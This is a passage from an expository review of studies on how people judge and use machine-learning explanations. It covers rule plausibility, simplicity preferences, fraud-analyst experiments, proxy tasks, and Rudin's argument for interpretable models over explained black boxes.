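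For rules about cities' quality of living, the preference for longer rules disappeared (τ fell from 0.20 to −0.03). For mushrooms, it weakened but remained significant (τ fell from 0.37 to 0.28). Assuming the judgments are independent, the first change is unlikely to be chance (p is about 0.01), but the second could easily be chance (p is about 0.3). The new questions also raised the share of people who failed the screening from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms, so the people who remained may just have been more careful. Still, the result suggests that people sometimes find a rule more plausible because they have misunderstood it, which fits badly with Fürnkranz and colleagues' view that comprehension is a prerequisite for plausibility.

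Another experiment showed participants how many films matched each rule and what percentage of them the rule classified correctly. One rule predicted that English-language films are bad, which was true of 518 out of 995 (52%). A longer rule made the same prediction for English-language films released in 2010, which was true of 29 out of 55 (53%). With so few films, the true figure for the longer rule could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 66%, so the one-point difference is not good evidence that it is more accurate. Participants preferred rules with higher percentages (τ = 0.24), but the number of films had no significant effect (τ = −0.08, p = 0.36). Longer rules tend to have higher percentages and cover fewer cases, so an interface that shows percentages may lead people to favour long rules because of percentages based on too few cases.

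Fürnkranz and colleagues also considered the weak evidence effect, in which weak evidence for a conclusion makes people believe it less. In a forensic study, participants became less confident of a suspect's guilt after seeing evidence that weakly supported it. This effect would make long rules less convincing if their extra conditions seemed only slightly relevant. As a first step towards testing this, the team asked other workers how relevant each condition or attribute seemed. For rules about quality of living and mushrooms, people tended to prefer the rule whose most relevant part was rated more relevant (τ = 0.31 and 0.27). Average relevance correlated with preference about as strongly for quality of living (τ = 0.29), but the correlation was slightly negative for mushrooms (τ = −0.11).

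A single convincing condition may therefore be enough to make people accept a rule, and longer rules are more likely to contain one. But the experiment doesn't test the weak evidence effect. A direct test would add a weak condition to a rule and check whether the rule's ratings fell.

The last candidate was the recognition heuristic, the tendency to assume that a familiar thing scores higher than an unfamiliar one. For example, people often guess that Hong Kong has more inhabitants than Chongqing, which has about four times as many. A longer rule is more likely to include a familiar name. The team estimated familiarity with PageRank, a score based on the links between Wikipedia articles, and found no significant correlation with plausibility. This is a weak test because an article's links are a poor measure of whether an online worker has heard of its subject.

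Earlier work by the same researchers suggests that people also care whether a rule's conditions are related. People were more likely to trust a rule about cities that combined "European capital of culture" with many book publishers than one that combined it with many airlines. The researchers also found that an algorithm can look for rules with related conditions without losing much accuracy.

### Experts and students who preferred larger models

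Most participants in these experiments knew little about the topics. Fürnkranz and colleagues also cite a 1993 paper by Kononenko, who found that medical experts rejected the rules from a decision tree because they were too short. The experts preferred explanations from a naive Bayes classifier, a model that treats each fact about a patient as separate evidence and adds up the evidence for and against each diagnosis. The naive Bayes explanation listed every fact about a patient, whereas a tree might use only three.

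Kononenko later wrote in *Machine learning for medical diagnosis* that "long discussions with physicians" had confirmed the value of these explanations. Doctors are the right audience, but discussions are not a controlled test of length. The two models also differed in form, and naive Bayes was often more accurate, beating six other algorithms on five of eight medical problems in one comparison. The doctors may have liked seeing evidence for and against a diagnosis, or noticed that the diagnoses were better. To isolate the effect of length, one could show doctors the same naive Bayes diagnosis with either all of the evidence or only the three most important items.

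Gamberger and Lavrač kept each diagnostic rule short and listed other facts that tend to go with the diagnosis. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, medical experts found the rules more plausible with these supporting facts. This could be a practical compromise, because the model stays small and only the explanation gets longer.

Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) asked 100 students to compare trees and rule sets built from two datasets. The students found larger models more understandable for data about labour contracts, but preferred smaller ones for data about contact lenses. Allahyari and Lavesson suggest that the students knew more about work than about lenses, and that extra steps help people who can make sense of them. But with only two datasets, any other difference between them could be the cause. The models also came from six algorithms, so models that differed in size could also differ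 in format.

### When people prefer fewer causes

Psychologists have found a strong preference for simplicity in a different setting. In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (Lombrozo, 2007), students diagnosed an alien with two symptoms. One disease always caused both symptoms, and two other diseases each caused a different one. With no information about how common the diseases were, 96% of the students chose the single disease.

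Choosing the single disease could be sensible, because having two diseases is usually less likely than having one. So in a further experiment, 144 students learned how many aliens had each disease. In one version, 50 of 750 aliens had the single disease, and 268 and 280 had the other two. If the diseases are independent, about $268 \times 280 / 750 \approx 100$ aliens have both, so the two-disease explanation is twice as likely. Even so, 67% of students in that group chose the single disease.

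Lombrozo varied these numbers and found that the students' choices roughly followed

$$\frac{\text{share choosing one disease}}{\text{share choosing two}} \approx 4 \times \frac{P(\text{one disease})}{P(\text{two diseases})}$$

As a group, the students took account of the probabilities but behaved as if the simpler explanation had started out four times as likely (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 6). In the example, this gives odds of $4 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 2$ to 1 for the simpler explanation, or 67%. When the two-disease explanation was ten times as likely, 39% still chose the single disease.

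The preference mostly disappeared when students didn't have to work out the joint probability themselves. In a version where two diseases were 1.5 times as likely as one, 61% chose the single disease. When Lombrozo told another group how many aliens had each pair of diseases, only 17% did. So people seem to use simplicity as a substitute for a probability they don't have.

This habit can also distort what people remember. In another experiment, students saw pictures of individual aliens instead of totals, and about 7% of the aliens had the single disease. When the two-disease explanation was twice as likely, students who still chose the single disease later estimated that 19% of aliens had it, while those who chose two diseases estimated 8%.

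### Do these findings conflict?

Lombrozo's students preferred simple explanations and Fürnkranz and colleagues' participants did not, but Lombrozo counted the diseases in an explanation, while Fürnkranz and colleagues counted the conditions in a rule about mushrooms. A user can check those conditions, so a longer rule seems to offer more evidence. Nobody has observed the extra disease, and the explanation fails if the alien doesn't have it. The two results are compatible because the same person could reasonably want more evidence and fewer assumptions.

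*Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation* supports a similar account. Its experiments suggest that people treat simplicity as a sign that an explanation was likely before they consider the data, and complexity as a sign that it fits the data well. The preference for simplicity was stronger when causes always produced their effects than when they only sometimes did, and stronger for physical systems than for social ones. The diseases in Lombrozo's experiments always caused their symptoms, while rules about cities or films describe loose social patterns.

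The preference for fewer causes also depends on the kind of causal explanation. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports a study of 544 adults. Their preference was strongest when they chose between one and two causes of two separate effects, as with the aliens. It was modest when either one cause or two could explain a single effect, and it reversed under another causal structure. Zemla et al. (2023) found in five experiments that people care less about having few causes when the explanations describe how the causes work. Designers who cite psychology to support short explanations should therefore check that the experiments used explanations similar to theirs.

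Some of the disagreement about models also arises because studies measure different things. Huysmans and colleagues found that people made more mistakes with larger models, while Kononenko reported which explanations doctors said they liked. These findings are compatible, since a long explanation may be both harder to use and more convincing.

Allahyari and Lavesson suggest that familiarity with the subject made people prefer larger models. But Piltaver and colleagues' respondents rated smaller trees as more comprehensible, even though the trees classified animals, a familiar subject. Both teams asked for opinions about whole models, so the difference between opinion and performance can't explain the conflict. Perhaps Allahyari and Lavesson's students were responding to the format or content of the larger models rather than their size.

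### Using ratings safely

Ratings can show whether people accept a model, but they can't replace a test of understanding. Lage and colleagues found that ratings of difficulty correlated with response times, but in other experiments ratings did not predict how well people did a task.

Researchers should therefore measure performance separately, and preferably first. Sivaprasad et al. (2023), in *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, asked participants before and after they saw an explanation which facts about a patient had influenced a model's prediction of heart disease. Comparing the two sets of answers shows what participants learned from the explanation. They then rated the explanation on separate five-point scales for completeness, understandability and wordiness. With separate scales, participants can report that an explanation was clear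 but too long, which a single score would not show.

To measure understandability, Sivaprasad et al. asked participants whether they agreed that they understood how the model would behave for another patient. Researchers can check this belief with a simulation test, in which participants predict the model's output. People who rate their understanding highly but predict wrongly have an illusion of understanding, which may be worse than knowing they are confused.

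It also helps to include some false explanations. If people accept them as readily as true ones, their ratings measure only how persuasive the explanations are. People may also rank the same explanations differently depending on whether they are asked how "plausible", "satisfying" or "easy to understand" each one is.

Giving people the model they prefer may not help them do better work, either. In *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025) built 92 versions of an additive model of bike rentals. All were similarly accurate but differed in which inputs they used, how many interactions they showed, how detailed the curves were, and whether some curves could only rise or only fall. The 108 participants, who all had management experience, rated how helpful several versions were. An algorithm used these ratings to choose a version for each of 53 people, and the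 other 55 got one at random. Everyone then wrote five insights that would be useful to a manager.

The algorithm chose 44 different versions for the 53 people. Rosenberger and colleagues take this as evidence that people need different models, but picking versions at random would have produced about 40. They also report that individuals' ratings were consistent. However, someone who rated every version as helpful would get a perfect score on their measure of consistency without preferring any version.

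Personalization didn't improve the insights. On a six-point scale, they averaged 1.82 with a personalized model and 1.88 with a random one (p = 0.66). Judging from the published figures, any improvement was probably at most about 0.2 points, although this estimate is somewhat too precise because the test treated each person's five insights as independent. Ratings of usefulness were also nearly identical, at 5.98 and 5.97 out of 7. Most of the insights simply described the graphs, so a harder task might reveal a benefit.

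## Testing explanations with experts at their own work

An application-grounded evaluation directly tests whether an explanation helps professionals do their jobs, by having them use it in their real work. People's opinions of an explanation and their scores on exercises don't show this.

### Setting up the test

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues list four requirements for testing explanations with experts: the real task, real data, real users, and a comparison that can isolate the effect of the explanation.

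A test on the real task should give users every option they normally have. Fraud analysts at an online shop, for example, can approve a payment, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague. Without the third option, they have to guess when they would normally ask for help. The test should use past cases that the users have not seen before and whose outcomes are known, in the same proportions as in their normal work.

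The measure should reflect how the organization will use the decisions. *Explainable machine learning for public policy* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2023) describes a mental health programme whose staff could contact only 200 people at a time. A good measure would be how many of the 200 people chosen needed help. Overall accuracy would mostly reflect decisions about people the programme could not contact.

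The experimenter then randomly assigns each case to one of at least three arms. Users see the facts of the case alone, the facts and the model's prediction, or the facts, the prediction and an explanation. A fourth arm can show a meaningless explanation as a placebo.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Prediction only against no model | The value of the prediction |
| Prediction and explanation against prediction only | The value of the explanation |
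| Prediction and explanation against no model | The two together |
| Real explanation against a meaningless one | The content of the explanation, as opposed to having something extra to read |

Without the prediction-only arm, an experimenter can measure only the combined effect of the prediction and its explanation. Amarasinghe and colleagues give the example of a study by Lundberg and colleagues, in which five anaesthetists judged the risk that a patient's blood oxygen would fall during surgery. They did better with explained predictions than with no model. But accurate predictions alone might have helped them just as much, and the study had no arm to test this.

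The same arms can test a simple model. In the prediction-only arm, experts see the simple model's predictions but not its workings. To find out whether the simple model is better than an explained black box, the experimenter needs another arm, in which experts see the predictions of an equally accurate black box with post-hoc explanations.

### Two experiments with the same fraud analysts

*How can I choose an explainer* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports a three-stage test with three professional fraud analysts who review payments to a large online retailer. The retailer's model, a type of tree ensemble, gives each payment a risk score. The system handles most payments automatically, and the analysts mainly review those with middling scores, where the model is least certain. The researchers tested SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter, which score each input's contribution to a prediction.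 Each explanation listed the six inputs that mattered most, in red if they raised the risk score and green if they lowered it.

| What the analysts saw | Payments | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate payments declined | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
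| Score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| Score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

The team had selected the payments so that about half were fraudulent, so someone who approved everything would have been about 50% accurate. Seeing the score made the analysts faster but less accurate (p = 0.08, significant at the team's 10% threshold). Adding explanations raised accuracy by 6 to 9 percentage points, but this gain was not significant, and the analysts still did best with the facts alone.

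The lower accuracy in the score-only arm may be partly due to its higher share of fraud. The published percentages imply that 53% of its payments were fraudulent, compared with 46% in the facts-only arm. The analysts approved about three-quarters of the payments in both arms, so they made more mistakes where there was more fraud. Giving fraudulent and legitimate payments equal weight shrinks the fall in accuracy from 11 points to about 7.

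In a follow-up published in 2024, Amarasinghe and colleagues tested the same three analysts on new payments, with 500 in each arm. They kept the real fraud rate of 15%, let analysts escalate a payment to a senior colleague, and added two placebo arms. One highlighted six randomly chosen inputs, and the other showed irrelevant details such as the last two digits of an IP address.

They also measured mistakes in money. By their estimates, a legitimate $100 sale is worth $400 to the retailer, because the customer will probably come back. Declining it costs $80 on average, since some customers pay another way and most return. Approving a fraudulent $100 payment costs $300. The measure, percent dollar regret, is the share of possible revenue that the analysts' mistakes lose:

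$$\text{regret} = \frac{0.8\,V_{\text{legitimate, declined}} + 3\,V_{\text{fraudulent, approved}}}{4\,V_{\text{legitimate}}}$$

where each $V$ is the total dollar value of the payments in that group. The team chose these weights partly by consulting the analysts after the experiment. It would have been safer to fix them beforehand, although the team reports that other values led to the same conclusions.

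| What the analysts saw | Regret | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Escalated | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 s |
| Score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51.3 s |
| Score and SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67.3 s |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 65.6 s |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 57.7 s |
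| Score and random inputs | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 s |
| Score and irrelevant details | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62.2 s |

Accuracy is a poor measure here. Someone who approved every payment would be 85% accurate, which is better than any arm in the table. But if fraudulent and legitimate payments are of similar value, that person's regret would be about 13%, which is worse than any arm's.

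None of the three explanation methods significantly changed regret, accuracy or escalations compared with the score alone. SHAP slowed the analysts by about 16 seconds (p = 0.01) and TreeInterpreter by about 14 seconds (p = 0.03). Analysts with SHAP were still 12 seconds faster than analysts with only the facts, because the score itself saved 28 seconds. A two-arm study without the prediction-only arm would have missed the slowdown from SHAP.

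The average times include a penalty of 600 seconds for each escalated payment. Without the penalty, the averages are about 44 seconds with the facts alone, 38 with the score, 42 to 49 with real explanations, and 49 to 53 with meaningless ones. So most of the time saved by the score came from fewer escalations. The meaningless explanations took at least as long as the real ones, which suggests that the delay came from reading six extra lines, whatever they contained.

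The analysts felt that the real explanations helped. They said they were sure of their decisions 24% of the time with the score alone, and over ten percentage points more often with real explanations. They were less confident with the meaningless explanations, so they could tell the difference, but this did not lead them to escalate more payments. In interviews, they asked for explanations that linked the highlighted inputs to past decisions or rearranged the screen to make the relevant information more prominent.

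### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the different conclusions to the changes they made to the experiment's design. They describe the earlier gain in accuracy from explanations as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues report that it was not. Explanations therefore did not significantly improve decisions compared with the score alone in either experiment.

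The two experiments' results conflict on the effect of the score, which lowered accuracy by 11 points in the first and raised it by 6 in the second (p = 0.03). The change in the fraud rate doesn't explain this. If the second experiment's accuracy is recalculated as though half of the payments were fraudulent, the score still raises it, from 65% to 69%, and the three explanation methods lower it by 3 to 5 points. The first experiment's small samples are a likelier cause, although in the second experiment the analysts also had more practice and could escalate difficult payments.

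Changing the measure altered one conclusion. In the second experiment, the score improved accuracy because analysts declined fewer legitimate payments. It hardly affected regret because they missed just as many frauds, and under the team's weights, a missed fraud costs nearly four times as much as a declined sale of the same value.

The second experiment was also too small to show that explanations have no effect. Each arm contained only about 75 frauds. Analysts caught fewer of them in every arm with an explanation than with the score alone, but the drop from 49% to 38% has a margin of error of about 16 points, so the explanations may have made analysts miss more fraud or may have helped slightly. Because every explanation described the same tree ensemble, the experiments also don't show how the analysts would have done with a simple model.

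### Whether simplified tasks predict the result

Tests with professionals are expensive, so it would be convenient if a simplified task gave the same answer. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether it does, using online workers. Participants saw photographs of 24 meals, and the question was whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered correctly 75% of the time.

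In the simplified task, a form of forward simulation, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the real task, 102 people answered the question themselves. Most saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, while one smaller group saw the recommendation alone and another had no AI. One type of explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognized, and the other showed four meals it had identified as similar.

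| | Simplified task | Real task |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation that most people preferred | Similar meals (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
| Explanation that most people trusted more | Similar meals (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong, with similar meals | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong, with ingredients | 41% | 48% |

The simplified task did not reveal the most important difference between the explanations. People predicted the AI equally well with both, but in the real task they overcame its mistakes much more often when they saw similar meals (p = 0.01). Ratings in the real task were also misleading, because people preferred the explanation that left them more likely to accept a mistake. Ratings in the simplified task favoured the better explanation, but the team could only know it was better by running the real task. The team repeated both experiments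 and got the same main results.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the tasks demand different amounts of attention. People have to study an explanation to predict an AI's answer from it, but they can make their own decision without reading it. In a small study that supports this, 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, which presumably made them study the explanations. Eight of them preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the simplified task.

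The experiment provides less evidence about whether explanations help at all. People with explanations were 74% accurate, compared with 68% for people who saw only the AI's recommendations ($p$ = 0.02). But the analysis treated over 2,000 answers as independent, and only 19 people were in the group without explanations, so the evidence is weaker than the $p$-value suggests. People with explanations still did no better than the AI alone.

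One experiment with laypeople can't show how often simplified tasks mislead, but it shows that a human-grounded result doesn't always carry over to real decisions. A simulation test measures what people can do with an explanation when they have to study it. Slack and colleagues' result suggests that more people can follow a small tree than a logistic regression, but not that a busy doctor would check the tree's reasoning. Researchers can still use simulation to drop explanations that nobody can follow, then test the rest on real decisions.

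### Professionals who check models

Some professionals study a model to decide whether anyone should use it. Readable models proved very valuable for this in the pneumonia project. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company each study a model that predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Six participants had an additive model, and five had SHAP explanations of a tree ensemble with almost the same accuracy (0.907 and 0.904).

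The team had planted four faults in the data. In one, they changed the recorded age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, so the predicted chance of a high income jumped at that age. Only 4 of the 11 participants questioned this. Three noticed that two inputs recorded the same information about education, three questioned the arbitrary grouping of working hours, and one noticed that a single type of employer appeared under three names. On average, each participant found one of the four faults, although the team asked about every affected input and gave credit for any sign of suspicion. One participant with the additive model saw the jump at 38 and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

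Unlike the asthma rule, high earnings at 38 are not obviously absurd, so people can more easily explain away this kind of visible fault. Participants still rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, who saw charts from either the additive model or SHAP. Those who saw the additive model's charts answered questions about them more accurately and reported less mental effort. This is fairly direct evidence for favoring a simpler model over a black box with added explanations when the two are equally accurate, though the charts differed as well as the models.

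Reading the charts more accurately did not make people more cautious. About two-thirds of participants rated the model favourably for deployment, and the average rating didn't differ significantly between the two tools. It also didn't differ significantly for people who saw charts with the input names scrambled, so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. The scrambled charts did make people less confident that the model was reasonable, especially if they had the additive model, but apparently not enough to change their recommendation.

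The team also asked survey respondents what the charts' score axes meant. At most 6% of the answers for any type of chart were fully accurate, and around half showed no understanding. People with more machine learning experience read the charts better and were less willing to deploy the model, but the team had not planned that analysis in advance.

Doctors did better in a similar exercise. In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) asked 12 doctors at a German university hospital to review an additive model that predicts deaths in intensive care. To make the model short enough to review, the team cut its inputs from 714 to 34 and limited the number of input pairs, which lowered its AUC from 0.872 to 0.850. The doctors studied 8 of its 68 graphs and judged 30 statements about them, such as whether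 a certain breathing rate carried the lowest risk. They were right 83% of the time, or about 66% after correcting for guessing, and typically said they were certain they understood the graphs.

The doctors disagreed, however, about which graphs contradicted medical knowledge and should be left out of the model. This is a serious problem for the argument that experts can make an additive model safe by editing it, because the result would depend on who edited it. Hegselmann and colleagues also found that complicated curves, weak effects and outliers made graphs harder to interpret, so doctors may be able to interpret some parts of a model but not others.

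Hegselmann and colleagues call their study application-grounded, but it had no comparison group and did not measure whether the doctors' edits made the model safer. A stronger test would be to plant harmful patterns in some graphs, then count how many of those graphs the doctors removed and how many sound ones they removed by mistake.

### Practical obstacles and remedies

The retailer had only three fraud analysts available. With so few people, experimenters can randomly assign cases, rather than people, to arms, have everyone work in every arm, and account for differences between people in the analysis, as Amarasinghe and colleagues did. They can also give the same case to different analysts in different arms, so that easy or difficult cases don't favour one arm. But the result applies only to those three analysts. A claim about fraud analysts in general would require repeating the experiment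 at other companies.

Taking part also takes experts away from their daily work, which AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023) mentions as one of the difficulties of the fraud study. One remedy is to build the experiment into the system the analysts normally use, which would randomly show or hide the explanation for each new case. But researchers may never learn whether a payment declined in a live system was legitimate, so senior colleagues would have to investigate a random sample of declined payments.

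Costly errors are often rare, so measuring them can take many cases. Detecting a rise from 49% to 59% in the share of frauds caught takes about 390 frauds per arm by the usual statistical standards. At a fraud rate of 15%, each arm needs about 2,600 payments, or roughly 30 hours of work. If half of the payments are fraudulent, about 770 payments per arm are enough. Experimenters can include extra frauds, calculate the error rates for fraudulent and legitimate payments separately, and combine them using the real fraud rate. However, people may change their behaviour when fraud is common. The analysts in the first experiment still approved most payments, but they might have grown more suspicious over a longer period, so it is worth checking the result on a smaller set with the real fraud rate.

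People also learn during a study. In the second fraud experiment, the analysts always saw the facts alone first, then the score, then the explanations, starting with SHAP and ending with the placebos. Amarasinghe and colleagues acknowledge that the analysts may have been slower with SHAP than with random inputs because they had not yet learned to ignore unhelpful explanations. A practice period that doesn't count towards the results would reduce this problem, and so would varying the order so that each arm comes early for some analysts and late for others.

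If people learn something lasting from explanations, varying the order will make the comparison understate the benefit. An analyst who learns from SHAP which inputs signal fraud will still use that knowledge later, when the explanation is hidden. It is then better to give each arm to a separate group, if there are enough experts, or to measure everyone without explanations first. The analysts also pointed out that they normally improve through feedback, which the experiment did not provide. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest giving people a training period and a performance review in each arm, and comparing only the decisions they make afterwards.

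## Weighing a simple model against an accurate black box

The fraud experiments compared several explanations of the same black box. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organizations should instead replace black boxes in high-stakes decisions with models that people can read. Whether this is good advice depends on how much accuracy the replacement loses and whether people understand it better.

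### Rudin's argument

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates the black box. The imitation can't be perfect, because then people could use it instead of the black box. So every such explanation is wrong somewhere, and users don't know where. An explanation that agrees with the black box for 90% of people misleads the other 10%.

An explanation that always matches a model's output can still give the wrong reason for it. COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all. Race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a model that uses race can imitate one that doesn't.

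Explanations can also leave out too much. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that influenced a neural network. Rudin shows two maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same.

The claim that explanations must be wrong holds for imitations of a whole model, but a narrower explanation can be exactly true. If a bank tells an applicant that $1,000 less debt would have secured the loan, anyone with access to the model can check this. Rudin objects that several different changes would usually reverse a decision, and the bank doesn't know which is easiest for the applicant. But Rudin also accepts that explanations can expose faults. After one neural network learned to use the word "portable", which identified the type of machine, on X-ray images, Rudin wrote that an interpretable model, "or even an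 explainable model", would have revealed this. That is optimistic, since most of the data scientists whom Kaur and colleagues observed did not question a planted fault that was visible in their charts.

The argument also depends on simple models being accurate enough. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, at least for structured data with meaningful inputs, such as a person's age or number of past arrests. Her main example is a rule list for predicting arrest within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences, and it predicts no arrest for everyone else. On records from Broward County, Florida, this list had similar error rates to COMPAS, which uses over 130 factors.

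An algorithm called CORELS found the list by minimizing

$$\frac{\text{training cases that } f \text{ gets wrong}}{\text{all training cases}} + \lambda \times (\text{number of rules in } f)$$

over all possible rule lists $f$. The number $\lambda$ sets the price of a rule. If it is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when doing so reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is a hard computational problem in general, but CORELS solved this case in under a minute.

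COMPAS is a weak baseline, however. Experts designed it without a machine learning algorithm, and Rudin suspects that it would be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison therefore shows that courts may not need a secret model, but not that three rules can match a good neural network. A 2018 credit-scoring competition run by the company FICO is better evidence. The organizers asked entrants to build a black box and explain it, but Rudin reports that interpretable models performed just as well, and an additive model won a prize.

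Simple models have other advantages in high-stakes work that don't depend on whether a judge can simulate them. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, and a judge who can't see inside it may not realize this. A model with fewer inputs also leaves less room for data-entry errors. If clerks make a mistake in 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake, while a form with three has a 3% chance.

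Rudin concludes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well, and considers making this a legal rule. A weaker rule would require organizations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. It would be easier to enforce because a regulator would not have to decide what counts as equal performance. Either rule would put pressure on companies that profit from keeping a model secret.

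### The Rashomon set

Rudin's explanation for why accurate simple models often exist is that a finite dataset can rarely single out one best model. The Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime, is the set of models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define it as

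$$\hat{R}(\mathcal{F}, \theta) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta \}$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the collection of models under consideration, $\hat{L}(f)$ is a model's average error on the training data, $\hat{f}$ is the model with the lowest error, and $\theta$ is the extra error one is willing to accept. The Rashomon ratio is the size of this set divided by the size of the whole collection. Suppose there are 10,000 possible trees and the best gets 20% of cases wrong. If $\theta$ is one percentage point and 300 trees have an error of 21% or less, the ratio is 3%.

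A large set of accurate models is more likely to include a simple one. All possible models can be pictured as points in a space, with similar models close together. If every model is within a certain distance of a simple one, and the accurate models fill a ball with that radius, at least one accurate model must be simple. Semenova and colleagues prove that accurate simple models exist under assumptions of this kind about how well a simple class of models can approximate a larger one.

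A large set of accurate models doesn't necessarily include a simple one, because the set could occupy a large but thin region that contains no simple models. For some data, such as photographs, there may be no simple model that comes close to the accuracy of a complex one. Rudin therefore writes only that a large set "probably" contains an interpretable model.

Measuring the set directly is difficult, so Semenova and colleagues suggest an easier check: running several standard algorithms. If a tree ensemble, a neural network and a logistic regression have similar accuracy on new data, the set may be large, and a search for a simple model is more likely to succeed. Similar accuracy is only a hint, since all three could be missing the same pattern.

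Semenova and colleagues also fitted models of increasing size to 52 datasets, using deeper trees for classification and higher-degree polynomials for regression. On every dataset, the training error first fell while the Rashomon ratio stayed about the same or rose. Then the error levelled off and the ratio shrank, because larger models added many more possibilities without improving the best one. The turning point was often a good choice of model size. Someone who fits trees of depth 1 to 10 can look for this point and choose the depth where it occurs.

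A large Rashomon set also creates a problem, because its models can disagree about individuals. One accurate tree might reject a loan applicant whom another would accept. Each tree's explanation would be faithful to its own decision, but neither would establish whether the applicant is a bad risk. Rudin sees the choice of models as an advantage, because experts can pick the one that makes most sense to them. But doctors in Hegselmann and colleagues' study disagreed about which parts of a model made sense, so the choice of expert could affect who gets a loan.

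### Where small models fall behind

Images and text are the clearest exceptions. A pixel means nothing by itself, so a rule list about pixels would be neither accurate nor informative. INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility* recommends trying simple models first but accepts that a black box may be the only feasible option for face detection, medical images or text generators such as ChatGPT.

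Rudin agrees that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, and proposes neural networks that people can interpret in a different way. One such network identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training images. It might find that the head resembles a typical clay-coloured sparrow's head, then add up the similarities for each species. These networks have been about as accurate as the networks they were built from. In 2021 slides, Rudin says that interpretable models can match the accuracy of black boxes in computer vision generally.

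But the bird network isn't a simple model, because a deep network still calculates the similarities, and a user can't follow how it calculated that two heads look alike. Rudin holds that each field needs its own definition of interpretability. Under a broad enough definition, the conflict with accuracy may disappear, but that wouldn't show that small models are accurate. Making language models sparse enough to study also lowers their performance.

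Some critics accept Rudin's case against explanations but not her claim about accuracy. In *Algorithmic Explainability*, Babic and Cohen (2023) call explainable AI "fool's gold", but warn that choosing an interpretable model may mean choosing a less accurate one, in medicine and elsewhere. They think we should face that choice openly.

The simpler models in the medical examples were less accurate. In the original pneumonia project, logistic regression was less accurate than neural networks, and Hegselmann and colleagues lost some accuracy by shortening their intensive care model. If a less accurate model misses more patients, some of them may die. But some of a black box's extra accuracy can come from patterns that would harm patients, such as the asthma rule.

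### How much accuracy simple models lose

A study by Sofie Goethals and colleagues found that a simple model could replace a black box "without sacrificing accuracy" on almost 70% of nearly 100 datasets, according to INSEAD Knowledge.

The study's own results are less favourable to simple models. The best black box beat the best simple model on 62 of the 90 datasets (68.89%), and the simple model did at least as well on the other 28. Most of the losses were small, so the article may have counted small losses as no loss, or it may have reversed the figure. The study measured performance mainly by F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases that are flagged. A count based on plain accuracy could differ somewhat.

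The simple models had at most seven leaves, rules or weights. The black boxes were random forests (a type of tree ensemble), neural networks and support vector machines, plus trees, rule sets and regressions with more than 50 parts. All the datasets were tables with two possible outcomes. The team chose the best model of each kind by its score on the test data, which favours the kind with more candidates. There were up to six black-box candidates and three simple ones, so part of the black boxes' small lead may be luck.

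The loss in accuracy from using a simple model also varied widely between datasets. On most, the two kinds of model were close in accuracy, but the black box was far more accurate on a few, and the simple model was on a few others. The black boxes' advantage tended to be larger when no straight boundary separated the two outcomes well, and smaller when many inputs were irrelevant.

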